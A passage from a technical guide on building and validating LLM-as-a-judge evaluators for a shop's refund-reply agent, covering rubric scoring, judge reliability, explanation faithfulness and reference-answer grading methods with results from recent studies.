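Suppose the shop applies this method to the reply "You can have store credit for the kettle. What's your order number?", and the agent already has the order number.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers the remedy that the policy allows | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Gives the deadline for accepting it | +3 | No | 0 |
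| Asks for information the agent already has | -4 | Yes | -4 |

The reply earns 1 of 8 possible points, or 0.125. The third row describes a fault, so "met" counts against the reply there, which can confuse a judge. If the judge wrongly answers "no" because the reply has that fault, the score rises to 5/8, or 0.625.

A single answer's score can fall below zero. A reply that only asked for the order number would get -4/8, or -0.5. HealthBench includes negative scores when it averages the conversations, then limits the mean to between 0 and 1. If two replies score 1 and -0.5, their mean is 0.25. Raising the negative score to zero first would double the mean to 0.5. Each conversation also counts equally, however many criteria it has, so five points count five times as much in an 8-point rubric as in a 40-point one.

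With points, a reply's merits can offset its faults. A reply that meets all three criteria above scores 0.5, which seems fair when the fault is a needless question but would not be if it were a forbidden $40 refund. The shop should check a rule like that with a separate pass/fail verdict, so that a friendly tone and a clear deadline can't make up for breaking it.

### How reliably judges apply the criteria

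Breaking a question into small criteria helps only if the judge assesses those criteria accurately. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 criteria with human labels. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on criteria the output meets and its accuracy on criteria the output doesn't meet, so guessing scores 50%. The best model reached 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on the much longer records of coding agents. Human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, though those labels partly came from their own work.

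Small error rates add up over a long checklist. If a judge is right 95% of the time on each of 12 criteria, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole list right only 54% of the time.

Peng and colleagues found two common kinds of error. Judges accepted partial evidence, which in the shop example would mean accepting "for a limited time" as meeting the deadline criterion. They also added requirements that weren't in the rubric, which would mean failing a reply that said "15 more days" because it gave no calendar date. On a sample of the coding records, a stricter prompt raised one model's score by 11.8 points and lowered another's by 9.2, so a team that changes its judge's model has to test the rubric's wording again. Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs of the same judge helped for the first three to five votes and very little after that.

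Grading the whole checklist in one call is cheaper than grading each criterion separately, but less accurate. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on instruction-following tasks, with the judges reasoning before each verdict. Grading one criterion per call raised balanced accuracy from 69.9% to 77.4% for a Qwen model and from 70.4% to 82.2% for GPT-4.1. The benchmark probably exaggerates this advantage because it includes only criteria on which four models had disagreed while grading whole checklists.

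The choice of method also affected how much the judges differed. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same responses. The scores ranged from 55% to 80% with whole checklists and no reasoning, and from 62% to 74% with separate criteria and reasoning.

When a judge scores several criteria together, the criteria can affect each other's verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared a judge's verdict on each HealthBench criterion alone with its verdict on the same criterion in a list of up to ten. For Qwen3-32B, 89% of verdicts matched, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. Randomness explains little of this, because the models agreed with themselves at least 98% of the time when repeating the same task. Reordering the list could also change a verdict.

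At Langfuse's typical cost per verdict, grading 200 replies on five criteria would cost $10 to $100 with separate calls, against $2 to $20 with one call per reply. The accuracy lost by grouping criteria varies. Peng and colleagues found small, mixed effects on research reports, but every model they tested lost accuracy on coding records once a call held four or five criteria. The shop's replies are short, so it could grade 50 of them both ways and pay for separate calls only if the verdicts differ.

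A single reliability figure for the whole rubric can hide one bad criterion. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) therefore recommends reporting wrong passes and wrong failures for each criterion.

### Rubrics written by models

A language model can write a rubric in seconds, but may not choose the criteria an expert would. *RubricBench* (2026) tests model-written criteria against yes/no criteria that experts wrote for 1,147 pairs of responses, based on the instructions alone. Its designers favored pairs in which length or formatting made the worse response look better, so a rubric that rewarded either would tend to pick the wrong response.

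*RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics written by models without examples were a poor match for human-written ones on medical and research tasks. The two sets shared few words, which good paraphrasing could explain, but a judge that compared their meanings also found only moderate similarity. Showing the model rubrics for similar requests helped. The shop could likewise show the model its refund policy and a few rubrics its support staff have written.

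Another approach generates many criteria and discards the weak ones. *Rubricon* (2026) has a judge apply each criterion to five responses from a stronger model and three from a weaker one, and uses the difference in pass rates to select criteria. This finds criteria that distinguish the two models, but it can undervalue a rule that both follow. For example, two careful agents would both pass "Never promises a card refund after day 30", but the shop still needs that criterion to catch a new version that breaks the rule.

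### Making "helpful" testable

Suppose the shop's manager writes that "the reply should be helpful". Two reviewers applying that rule could disagree about almost any reply, since one may value warmth and the other speed. The team can make the rule testable by specifying what a customer needs to learn from a reply about a refund: the decision, what happens next, and any deadline.

```text
Judge whether the reply gives the customer the information below.
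Do not judge whether the information is right.
Answer "yes", "no" or "unable to judge" for each criterion.
```

DECISION
Yes: The reply says the customer will get money back, store credit
     or neither.
No:  The reply leaves the outcome open, as in "you may be eligible".
If the reply asks a question instead of deciding, check the order record.
Label it "yes" if the agent needs the answer to decide, and "no" if
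the record already contains the answer.

NEXT STEP
Yes: The reply states what happens next and who does it, or states that
     nothing more is needed. A question to the customer counts as Yes.
No:  The customer can't tell whether to act. A link alone counts as No.

DEADLINE
Yes: The reply gives the last date or the number of days left for any
     offer that expires, or it makes no such offer.
No:  It mentions an offer that expires but not when.

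An empty or off-topic reply gets "no" for all three.
Use "unable to judge" only when the material needed for a decision is
missing or unreadable. Do not use it because a case is difficult.
```

The label definitions belong in the prompt. Phoenix lets developers attach a description to each label, but its guide advises against this because models often ignore the descriptions. A survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), reports that typical examples bring judges' scores closer to people's, while too much complexity moves them further apart. The team should therefore add a borderline case only when reviewers disagree about it.

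Ordinary code can turn the three answers into one label. Any "no" makes the reply "not helpful". If there is no "no" but at least one "unable to judge", the label is "unable to judge". Three "yes" answers make it "helpful". Here are four replies to customers whose offers expire, graded without the order record:

| Reply | Decision | Next step | Deadline | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You can have $40 in store credit for 15 more days. Reply 'yes' and I'll add it." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Helpful |
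| "We'll put $40 back on your card. Just fill in the returns form by Friday." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Helpful |
| "You may be eligible for store credit. Here's our returns page." | No | No | No | Not helpful |
| "Which of your two kettles do you mean?" | Unable to judge | Yes | Yes | Unable to judge |

If the second reply goes to the owner of the 45-day-old kettle, the correctness judge should fail it because it promises money that the policy forbids. The reply is still clear, and if the helpfulness judge failed it too, the team couldn't tell from the scores whether the agent had a problem with the policy or with its writing.

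In the last row, the judge can't determine whether the question was necessary without seeing the customer's orders. Without the third option, it would have to guess, and the guess would look like any other verdict. A "neutral" reply is of middling quality and can reasonably have a score of 0.5, but a reply labeled "unable to judge" should go unscored, like one with an unreadable verdict.

The team can read those cases to find out what to fix. If most of them lack an order record, the team can add it to the judge's input. If people who have the record still can't decide, the problem is the criterion. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the criteria in their source benchmarks because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, even though people had written or checked them. Some required the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a date. The shop would have the same problem with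 "follows the current refund policy" if it changed the policy and hadn't recorded which version applied to each test case.

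## What explanations add and how far they can be trusted

A judge can write out its reasons at three points. A reasoning model works through the case before it starts its answer, often in text that the developer never sees. The answer can then give an explanation before or after the label. A results table may store any of these as the "explanation", but they affect the verdict differently.

### Why the order matters

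A language model chooses each token using the prompt and the text it has already written, so an explanation can influence the label only if it comes first. A mistake in the explanation can then carry over to the label. For example, if the judge wrongly writes that the kettle came 25 days ago, the label will probably be wrong too.

An evaluator's score can change considerably depending on whether it gives the score or the explanation first. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), GPT-4 scored 25 sets of dialogues with faults such as repetition. Its average score was 5.34 when it gave its reasons first and 3.26 when it gave the score first, although the reasons were similar. The difference doesn't show which order was more accurate.

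A schema that forces the model to start with the label causes a further problem. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested judges that compare two responses. Three Qwen3 judges would have started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, and when forced to start with one on those pairs, they picked whichever response came first in the prompt. Even judges that did start with a verdict reasoned their way to the opposite one on up to 5.5% of pairs.

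With a reasoning model, the order of the label and explanation matters less because the model has usually reached a verdict before writing either. *Think-J* (2025) describes one such model, R1, as reasoning at length and then writing an explanation that summarizes the reasoning. The reasoning may also start from a conclusion. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that when the prompt asked for the verdict first, 62.8% of reasoning records had taken a side within the first third of the analysis, and later checks of that position were often shallow.

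### Experiments on accuracy

The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) stated that explanations make verdicts more accurate and closer to human judgment. Later experiments support this only for some tasks and models.

Reasoning before answering gives one of the larger gains in a judge's accuracy. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses. Turning on the 4-billion-parameter model's thinking mode raised accuracy by about 10.5 percentage points and used 1.82 times as much computation. The table compares this with three ways of helping the same model with thinking mode off. Accuracy is in percent, and the gain is the average over the four categories.

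| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Gain | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | – | 1.0× |
| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | +10.5 | 1.8× |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | +4.5 | 8.2× |
| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +6.2 | 1.4× |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | +4.9 | 1.3× |

Almost all of the gain from thinking came from the hard chat and reasoning categories. On safety, where the right verdict depends on a written policy, a rubric did better than thinking. The shop's correctness judge also applies a policy and already has a reference answer, so it may gain less than 10 points. Even with thinking, the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on hard chat and safety, which is worse than guessing.

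*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, but on safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes hurt. It helped when the judge had to verify intermediate steps, and hurt when it led the judge to consider things that didn't matter. The shop's tone judge may therefore do just as well without reasoning.

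The evidence for including a short explanation in the answer is weaker. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked judges for scores with and without a brief explanation first, then averaged the possible scores by their probabilities. Judges were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. When scoring single responses on RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B was 79.3% accurate without an explanation and 72.7% accurate with one, while GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed. Writing an explanation committed the model to one line of argument, so its probabilities bunched around one score and no longer showed slight preferences. But some small models needed the explanation when asked directly which of two responses was better. Without it, Prometheus 2's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%.

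Some of the apparent benefit of explanations may come from better-formatted verdicts. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 judges against human preferences on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, using macro-F1, which gives rare and common verdicts equal weight. Asking for explanations raised the average score by 1.4 points when the judge assessed five criteria in one call, but lowered it by 1.5 when each criterion had its own call. In the single-call test, the three judges that most often returned unreadable verdicts gained 7 points, and their share of readable verdicts rose by 10.9 points. Six of the other nine got worse. An output schema would make the verdicts readable without any explanation.

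*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that gave an explanation before the verdict, after it or not at all. Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. Compared with explaining first, it led judges to correctly pass more criteria that a response met, but also to wrongly pass more that the response failed. The researchers suggest that a bad explanation can mislead a weak judge. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), by contrast, most judges became less consistent without a prior explanation, although a few of the strongest stayed as consistent or improved.

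Arize recommends putting the explanation before the label but notes that this may only add cost and delay if the prompt is clear or the model already reasons. The shop can test this by running its judge on the same human-labeled replies with the explanation before the label, after it, and left out. The test can also include decision models, which give no explanation.

### Whether the explanation gives the real cause

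An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the verdict. Researchers can test this by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict and, if the verdict changes, checking whether the explanation cites that factor as a reason.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models compare pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of creative texts. They labeled one text in each pair as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the 2025 label, but its explanations never mentioned the date. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points on the creative texts, and its explanations never mentioned the date either. Qwen3-235B cited the date in 57% of its explanations on factual questions, but its choices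 still shifted by 32 points.

The study used older models and only 100 pairs from each dataset. Still, the shop could easily create a similar cue by including "version B (new)" in the judge's prompt. Reading the explanations probably wouldn't reveal the cue's effect, so the program should leave the version name out.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested a possible remedy on five small open models. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the text that supports them. It then has to base its scores on these notes alone and can't change them. The researchers showed judges two equivalent summaries with false labels for who or what wrote them, then revealed the true labels. Ordinary judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, while judges using the fixed notes did so in 5% to 22%. The notes also led to many more ties, which were usually right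 for equivalent summaries, so the method may help less when one text is clearly better.

A team can also test whether the reason an explanation cites caused the verdict. The judge's explanation for failing version A's kettle reply cites the promise of $40 back to the card. A developer can replace that promise with an offer of store credit, leave the rest alone, and run the judge again. If the promise caused the verdict, the label should change to "correct". If the developer instead removes the link to the returns form, which the explanation doesn't mention, the label should stay "incorrect".

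Each run needs a fresh call because, as *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) points out, seeing the earlier verdict could bias the new one. Running the judge several times on each version of the reply helps separate the effect of the edit from randomness. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) counts an edit as affecting a model's behavior if it changes the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change is 15 points or less. If the judge returned "incorrect" in 19 of 20 runs before the edit and 18 of 20 after it, something other than the promised refund probably causes the label.

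Judges can fail this kind of test badly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of how rubric wording affects verdicts, altered medical answers so that the verdict on one criterion should reverse. The judge reversed it in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, though some of the altered answers or criteria may have been unclear.

Another test changes the explanation. The developer replaces the judge's text with "the reply offers the same remedy as the reference answer" and has the judge generate the label from there. If the label changes to "correct", the label depends on the explanation. Even then, the judge may have based its original explanation on the wrong features of the reply. Writing the explanation before the label also doesn't seem to make it much more informative. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations written before the answer had no clear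 advantage over those written afterwards when other models used them to predict a model's answers.

A judge can also reach the right label for poor reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' reasons with those of human experts. In one case, a user wanted ads of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the response that the expert preferred. o3's explanation was that the other response broke the limit and left out the product's name, while o3-mini's cited the winner's emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters". Even the best models matched only about 40% of the experts' reasons. A judge like o3-mini could pass a refund reply merely because the reply claims to follow the policy.

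### How a fluent reason can hide a wrong label

Mikhailov and colleagues showed people 390 explanations written by judges, but not the request or the responses, and asked which response each explanation favored. When the judge's verdict was wrong, readers identified that verdict from 87% of the explanations and the right one from only 2%. The test measured what the explanations conveyed, not whether readers believed them, but it suggests that someone who reads only the explanation will rarely find a sign of the error.

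Suppose the kettle arrived on March 17. Store credit then ends on May 16, but version B offers it until May 31. The judge returns "correct" and explains, "The reply rightly refuses a card refund, offers store credit and gives the customer a clear deadline." Everything in the explanation is true, and a busy reviewer may accept it without counting the days. The reviewer might look more closely if the explanation were vague, such as "the reply is accurate and complete".

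Reviewers should therefore use the order record and the policy to label the reply before they see the judge's label or explanation. They can read the explanation afterwards and record any change of mind separately. Zheng and colleagues' reviewers were sometimes willing to switch to GPT-4's choice after reading its reasoning, but that doesn't show how often switching would have corrected a mistake.

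### When the label and the explanation disagree

Suppose version B instead gives the right date, May 16, and the reference answer reads "Delivered March 17. Store credit until day 60." The shop is using a judge that writes its label first, and it returns:

```json
{
  "label": "incorrect",
  "explanation": "The reference answer allows store credit until day 60. Day 60 after delivery on March 17 is May 16, so the reply agrees with it."
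}
```

The developer first checks the judge's raw output, in case the program has attached another case's explanation to this label. If the output matches, someone has to count the days, which confirms that the reply is right and the label is wrong. The model probably output "incorrect" because "May 16" and "day 60" looked different, and calculated the date only afterwards. Moving the explanation before the label may fix this. The team should then rerun both versions of the agent, since the new order could change other verdicts.

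The program shouldn't automatically replace a label with the one its explanation supports, because in the next case the explanation may be wrong. It can flag the conflict for a person instead. Zhang, Li and colleagues had a second model check whether each explanation supported its verdict, and the shop could do the same. Explanations and verdicts agreed better in seven of their eight settings when the verdict came first, perhaps because the model then writes an explanation to fit it. An automated check will make mistakes too. For example, the language model that Mikhailov and colleagues used to infer verdicts from explanations agreed with human readers only 72% of the time.

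### Finding causes in the failures

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful for debugging. If the explanation is that the agent promised a card refund on day 45, a developer can check that claim against the reply and the order record. If the claim is true, the agent broke the policy, regardless of what led the judge to its label.

Suppose version B fails 40 of the 200 test cases. A developer reads all 40 explanations, checks them against the records, and groups them by cause:

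| Reason in the explanation | Cases | What the developer finds | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises a card refund after day 30 | 18 | The reply breaks the policy | The agent |
| Gives no deadline for store credit | 11 | The rubric doesn't require one | The rubric, which should say so |
| Says day 60 instead of day 45 | 7 | The policy says day 60 | The reference answers |
| Various | 4 | Four unrelated mistakes by the agent | The agent, case by case |

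Only 22 of the 40 failures are the agent's fault. If the other 18 replies have no further errors, the pass rate rises from 80% to 89%. The team should make the same corrections for version A before comparing the two versions. A language model can do the first sorting, and Arize sells a tool that groups free-text notes into categories. A person still has to check what each group has in common. The team can later base its evaluator suite on these groups.

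Explanations can also show that graders agree on the facts but disagree about their importance. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes an answer to a Thai bar exam that left out the decisive section of the law. One human examiner and Claude 4.6 Opus both noted the omission, but the examiner gave the answer 1.0 and Claude gave it 5.5. Settling that dispute requires a rubric that specifies how many points to deduct for the omission, not a better judge model.

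An explanation can give a correct reason for a label but leave out others. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) studied model-written explanations of why a set of rules had denied requests. In one example, a family was ineligible for public housing both because its assets were too high and because it owned a suitable home. The model mentioned only the assets, so the family would still be refused if it reduced them and applied again. Among 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete reason for a denial, 37% left out something that would still block the request. Similarly, if a refund reply offers the wrong remedy and the wrong amount, a judge may mention only one of these errors. Asking the judge to list every error makes it less likely that a developer will fix one and find the case still failing.

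A developer who reads only the failures can find labels that are too harsh, but not ones that are too lenient. If the developer corrects the 18 outputs wrongly marked as failures and leaves the 160 passes unread, the pass rate can only go up. A reviewer should also read a random sample of those passes, without seeing the judge's explanations.

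## Checking correctness against a reference answer

Ordinary code can compare a reply with a reference answer when both texts are short and regular. The more the agent's wording varies, the more the comparison needs a language model.

Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return a kettle for a refund to their card. The reference answer is "30 days", and three runs of the agent produce "a month", "30 days, or 60 for members" and "within 30 days of delivery". The third is right. The second includes a made-up rule, since the shop has no members. "A month" is harder to judge. A month from July 1 is August 1, which is day 31, too late for a refund to the card. The shop therefore counts it as incorrect, though many people would accept it and it might be counted as correct in a general-knowledge quiz.

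### Seven methods on the same three answers

The verdicts for the encoder and the judge are the expected ones, since either can make mistakes. The other verdicts follow from each method's rules.

| Method | "a month" | "30 days, or 60 for members" | "within 30 days of delivery" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict the shop wants | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Exact match | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Match after normalization | Fail | Fail | Fail |
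| Pattern extraction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Numeric equivalence | Depends on the length of a month | Depends on the rule for two numbers | Pass |
| Word overlap (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Trained encoder | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably pass |
| Judge with written rules | Probably fail | Probably fail | Probably pass |

Exact match passes an output only if every character matches the reference, so it fails even "30 Days." Normalization fixes that case by converting both texts to lower case and removing punctuation, extra spaces and often articles, but the correct answer here still fails. Both methods are useful as a first check because neither will pass a wrong answer unless the reference is wrong too.

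Pattern extraction uses a regular expression, a description of a text pattern, to pull the answer out of a longer output. A pattern for the first number followed by "days" finds "30 days" in the last two outputs and nothing in "a month". The check passes the output with the invented rule for members because it ignores everything after the first match.

Numeric equivalence converts both answers to quantities before comparing them. Symbolic equivalence does the same for formulas, so that x + y equals y + x. Someone has to choose the conventions for conversion. For example, if the reference answer is "30 days", the answer "a month" passes when a month is defined as 30 days. Defining it as a twelfth of a year, about 30.4 days, puts the answer off by 1.4%, which exceeds the 1% tolerance for numerical answers in a grading prompt from *CompassVerifier* (2025). Tolerances suit measurements and rounded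 results but not exact amounts such as refunds, where a 1% tolerance would pass an agent that offered $39.60 instead of $40.

Word overlap gives partial credit for shared words. ROUGE-L, a common version, finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, and combines two shares:

P = shared words ÷ words in the output

R = shared words ÷ words in the reference

score = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

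The answer "within 30 days of delivery" has five words and shares two with the reference, so P is 0.4, R is 1 and the score is 0.57. The answer about members has six words and scores 0.50. A threshold of 0.55 would separate them correctly, but only because the wrong answer is one word longer. The correct answer "You can return it within 30 days of delivery" scores 0.36, lower than the wrong answer "60 days", which scores 0.50.

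A trained encoder is a small language model that reads the question, the output and the reference together and returns the probability that the output is correct. It resembles a decision model with one question built in. How it treats "a month" depends on its training examples.

A judge can follow written rules, so its verdicts depend heavily on how complete those rules are. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reprints a widely used prompt from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. Under its rules, an output is correct if it contains the important information in the reference and contradicts none of it. Extra detail and hedging are fine, but if the reference names Barack Obama's two daughters, adding a third name makes the answer incorrect. By analogy, adding a 60-day rule for members also makes an answer incorrect. Numbers must be right to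 the last significant figure of the reference, so if the reference is 120k, 115k passes and 113k fails. But another example in the prompt breaks that rule by accepting 1.75 for a height of 1.73 meters. The shop's prompt should specify that deadlines must be exact to the day.

### What pattern-based grading did to 36 models

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured how much these choices matter. They ran 36 open-weight models on 15 tasks and asked each model to finish with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. They extracted that answer with a regular expression and checked it with exact match for multiple-choice questions, ROUGE-L for questions about a passage, and a symbolic checker called Math-Verify for open-form mathematics. They took the true labels from another language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, which saw the question, the reference and the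 full output.

Pattern-based grading understated most models' scores, sometimes by a lot. The table separates the points lost because the program found no answer from those lost because it found one but wrongly rejected it. The last column gives the average change in a model's rank among the 36.

| Model and task type | Points lost | No answer found | Answer wrongly rejected | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
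| Llama-3 70B, open-form mathematics | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 | Down 13.3 |
| Llama-3 8B, open-form mathematics | 5.4 | 0.8 | 4.6 | Up 4.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B, passage questions | 28.7 | 0.0 | 28.7 | Down 2.1 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | 23.8 | 0.5 | 23.3 | Down 17.6 |

Llama-3 70B often left out the line that the pattern was meant to match. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the program found no answer in 92% of the model's outputs and understated the model's accuracy by 73 points. Llama-3 8B followed the format more often, so it moved up in the ranking and the 70B model moved down.

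Answers that followed the format could still be graded unfairly. Gemma-3 27B nearly always gave a readable answer to the passage questions but often used more words than the reference. A Falcon-3 model ended its answer with the correct number, 45, inside the typesetting code for a box, and was marked wrong.

Requiring a stricter format can make the agent perform worse. When the researchers told models to reply with only the final answer, average accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 73.6% to 43.1%, because the models could no longer write out their working. Rigid formats also don't suit the shop, because its customers don't want messages that end in "Final answer: store credit". And if the shop's evaluator relied on a fixed phrase, a version B that reworded the phrase would seem worse at refunds.

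### A small model trained to compare answers

As an alternative, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained an encoder with 210 million parameters on about a million of Nemotron's labels. Training took around 20 GPU-hours, and the encoder grades an answer in about 0.2 seconds on a laptop processor. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that agreed with Nemotron's labels.

| Task type | Pattern-based | Encoder | Encoder without the question | Encoder only when the pattern finds no answer |
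|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 90.5 |
| Passage questions | 73.0 | 89.2 | 84.2 | 75.2 |
| Open-form mathematics | 87.3 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 89.9 |

Removing the question mattered only for the passage questions, where the question often determines whether two phrases mean the same thing. The shop's evaluator should see the question too, because "30 days" is a good answer about card refunds but a bad one about store credit.

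The main limit is that both the training labels and the test labels came from Nemotron. Eleven people checked 3,212 of its labels and agreed with 97.5% of them. The researchers attribute a third of the 80 disagreements to answers that could reasonably go either way. They estimate the encoder's accuracy against people from its agreement with Nemotron (a) and Nemotron's agreement with people (r):

accuracy against people = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

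The encoder is right when it agrees with a correct label or disagrees with a wrong one. For the passage questions, its 89.2% agreement with Nemotron gives an estimated accuracy of 87.2%. This estimate assumes that the encoder is equally likely to agree with Nemotron's wrong and correct labels, which is doubtful for a model trained to imitate Nemotron. But even if the encoder repeated all of Nemotron's mistakes, its accuracy would fall only to 86.7%.

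Imitation of Nemotron's labels matters more when the encoder is compared with judges that never trained on them. The encoder beat Qwen-3 14B, a general model nearly 70 times its size, on five of the seven tasks that supplied the encoder's training data, but on only one of the other eight. Most of the margins were under two points, so the encoder still performs well for its size, but its lead over large judges seems to come mainly from tasks it trained on.

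None of the 15 tasks resembles a refund conversation. The shop could try the published encoder on replies that its staff have labeled, but its 200 test cases are too few to train its own, since even the smallest training set in the study had 100,000 examples.

### Judges with and without the reference

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much seeing the reference answer helps a judge. They had a small Qwen model answer the hardest problems in MATH, then measured how closely several graders agreed with Math-Verify. They used Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

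| Grading method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the reference | 0.72 |
| The same problems as multiple choice | 0.26 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter model given the reference answer did far better than a 671-billion-parameter model without it. Multiple choice did worst because a model can often pick the right option without being able to produce the answer. In a separate test on a two-option benchmark, a model trained on the answer options alone chose correctly 83% of the time without seeing the questions.

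The researchers then graded answers to natural-language questions from two other benchmarks by hand. Small judges that were given the reference answer again agreed with human graders almost as well as two people agreed with each other. When the strongest judges had no reference answer, more than 80% of their errors were passing incorrect answers. A shop that graded its agent's refund replies without references would therefore probably overestimate how often the agent is right.

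These tests favor reference-based judges somewhat. The human graders, like the models, compared each output with the reference, so the study measures how well models match answers, which shows correctness only if the reference is right. The researchers removed more than half of the questions, keeping only those that both graders considered specific enough to have one correct answer. The mathematics test treats a checker's verdicts as the truth, but the same checker wrongly rejected many correct answers in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' study, perhaps because of how the extracted text was passed to it.

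### When the reference contradicts what the judge has learned

Judges have usually learned some of the answers during training, and this can interfere with comparing an output to the reference. Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing correct references with false ones. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they changed "Shere Khan" to "Bing Russell", then gave the judge an output with each answer. A judge that follows the reference should fail "Shere Khan" and pass "Bing Russell".

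They tested 13 judges on four sets of questions. The table gives the judges' accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the false reference was a random answer of the same type.

| Judge | True reference | False reference | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 44.3 |
| Qwen-3 4B, thinking | 98.3% | 58.3% | 40.0 |
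| Qwen-3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 |
| Qwen-3 30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 |

When the reference answer was false, GPT-4o correctly passed only 14% of the outputs that matched it. Further tests suggest that the judges' own knowledge was the cause. The gap almost disappeared when the false reference was an answer the judge itself had given, and it was small for facts that change quickly.

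Lee and colleagues' results contradict their conclusion that greater capability doesn't solve the problem. They base that conclusion on the finding that larger models without thinking did no better than smaller ones, which the results for the two plain Qwen-3 models confirm. But GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every set of questions, and thinking cut the 30-billion-parameter model's loss on SciQ by almost three quarters.

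Thinking helped the 4-billion-parameter model much less on SciQ, though it cut the loss by about half or more on two of the other three sets when the false references were random. On SciQ, thinking mostly changed the kind of error. Without it, the model rejected most outputs that matched the false reference. With it, the model passed 93% of those outputs, but also 76% of the outputs that contradicted the reference and were true in the real world.

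Prompts were less effective. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to write out its reasoning first increased the loss to 66.2, because it generated arguments that the reference was wrong.

The random replacements were often absurd, and a real outdated reference is usually more believable. With plausible false answers, GPT-4o lost 22 points on SciQ and 8 on a set of questions about current facts. The shop's policy is also private, so a judge has probably learned little about it, though it may have learned what other shops do. The shop can test its judge by changing "30 days" to "21 days" in 20 references and grading two replies against each, one that says "21 days" and one that says "30 days". The judge should pass the first and fail the second every time.

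### References that are incomplete, outdated or wrong

It's better to have the judge follow the reference answer and report possible errors in it in a separate field for a person to check. A judge that ignored a wrong reference would sometimes reach the right verdict, but the team couldn't predict when it would do so, and the faulty reference would stay in the dataset.

If a reference is incomplete, the judge can't use it to check every detail the agent adds. Suppose the reference is "store credit until day 60", and a reply also mentions that the credit doesn't cover shipping. The judge can't tell from the reference whether that detail is correct or invented. Accepting every addition that doesn't contradict the reference would let invented details pass, while rejecting all additions would fail replies that add correct, helpful ones. Either the judge or a separate evaluator needs to check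 additions against the refund policy.

The reference can also contain more than the customer asked for. If someone asks only whether they can have their money back, "no, but you can have store credit" may be enough, even though the reference includes a deadline. The test case should mark which facts the reply must contain.

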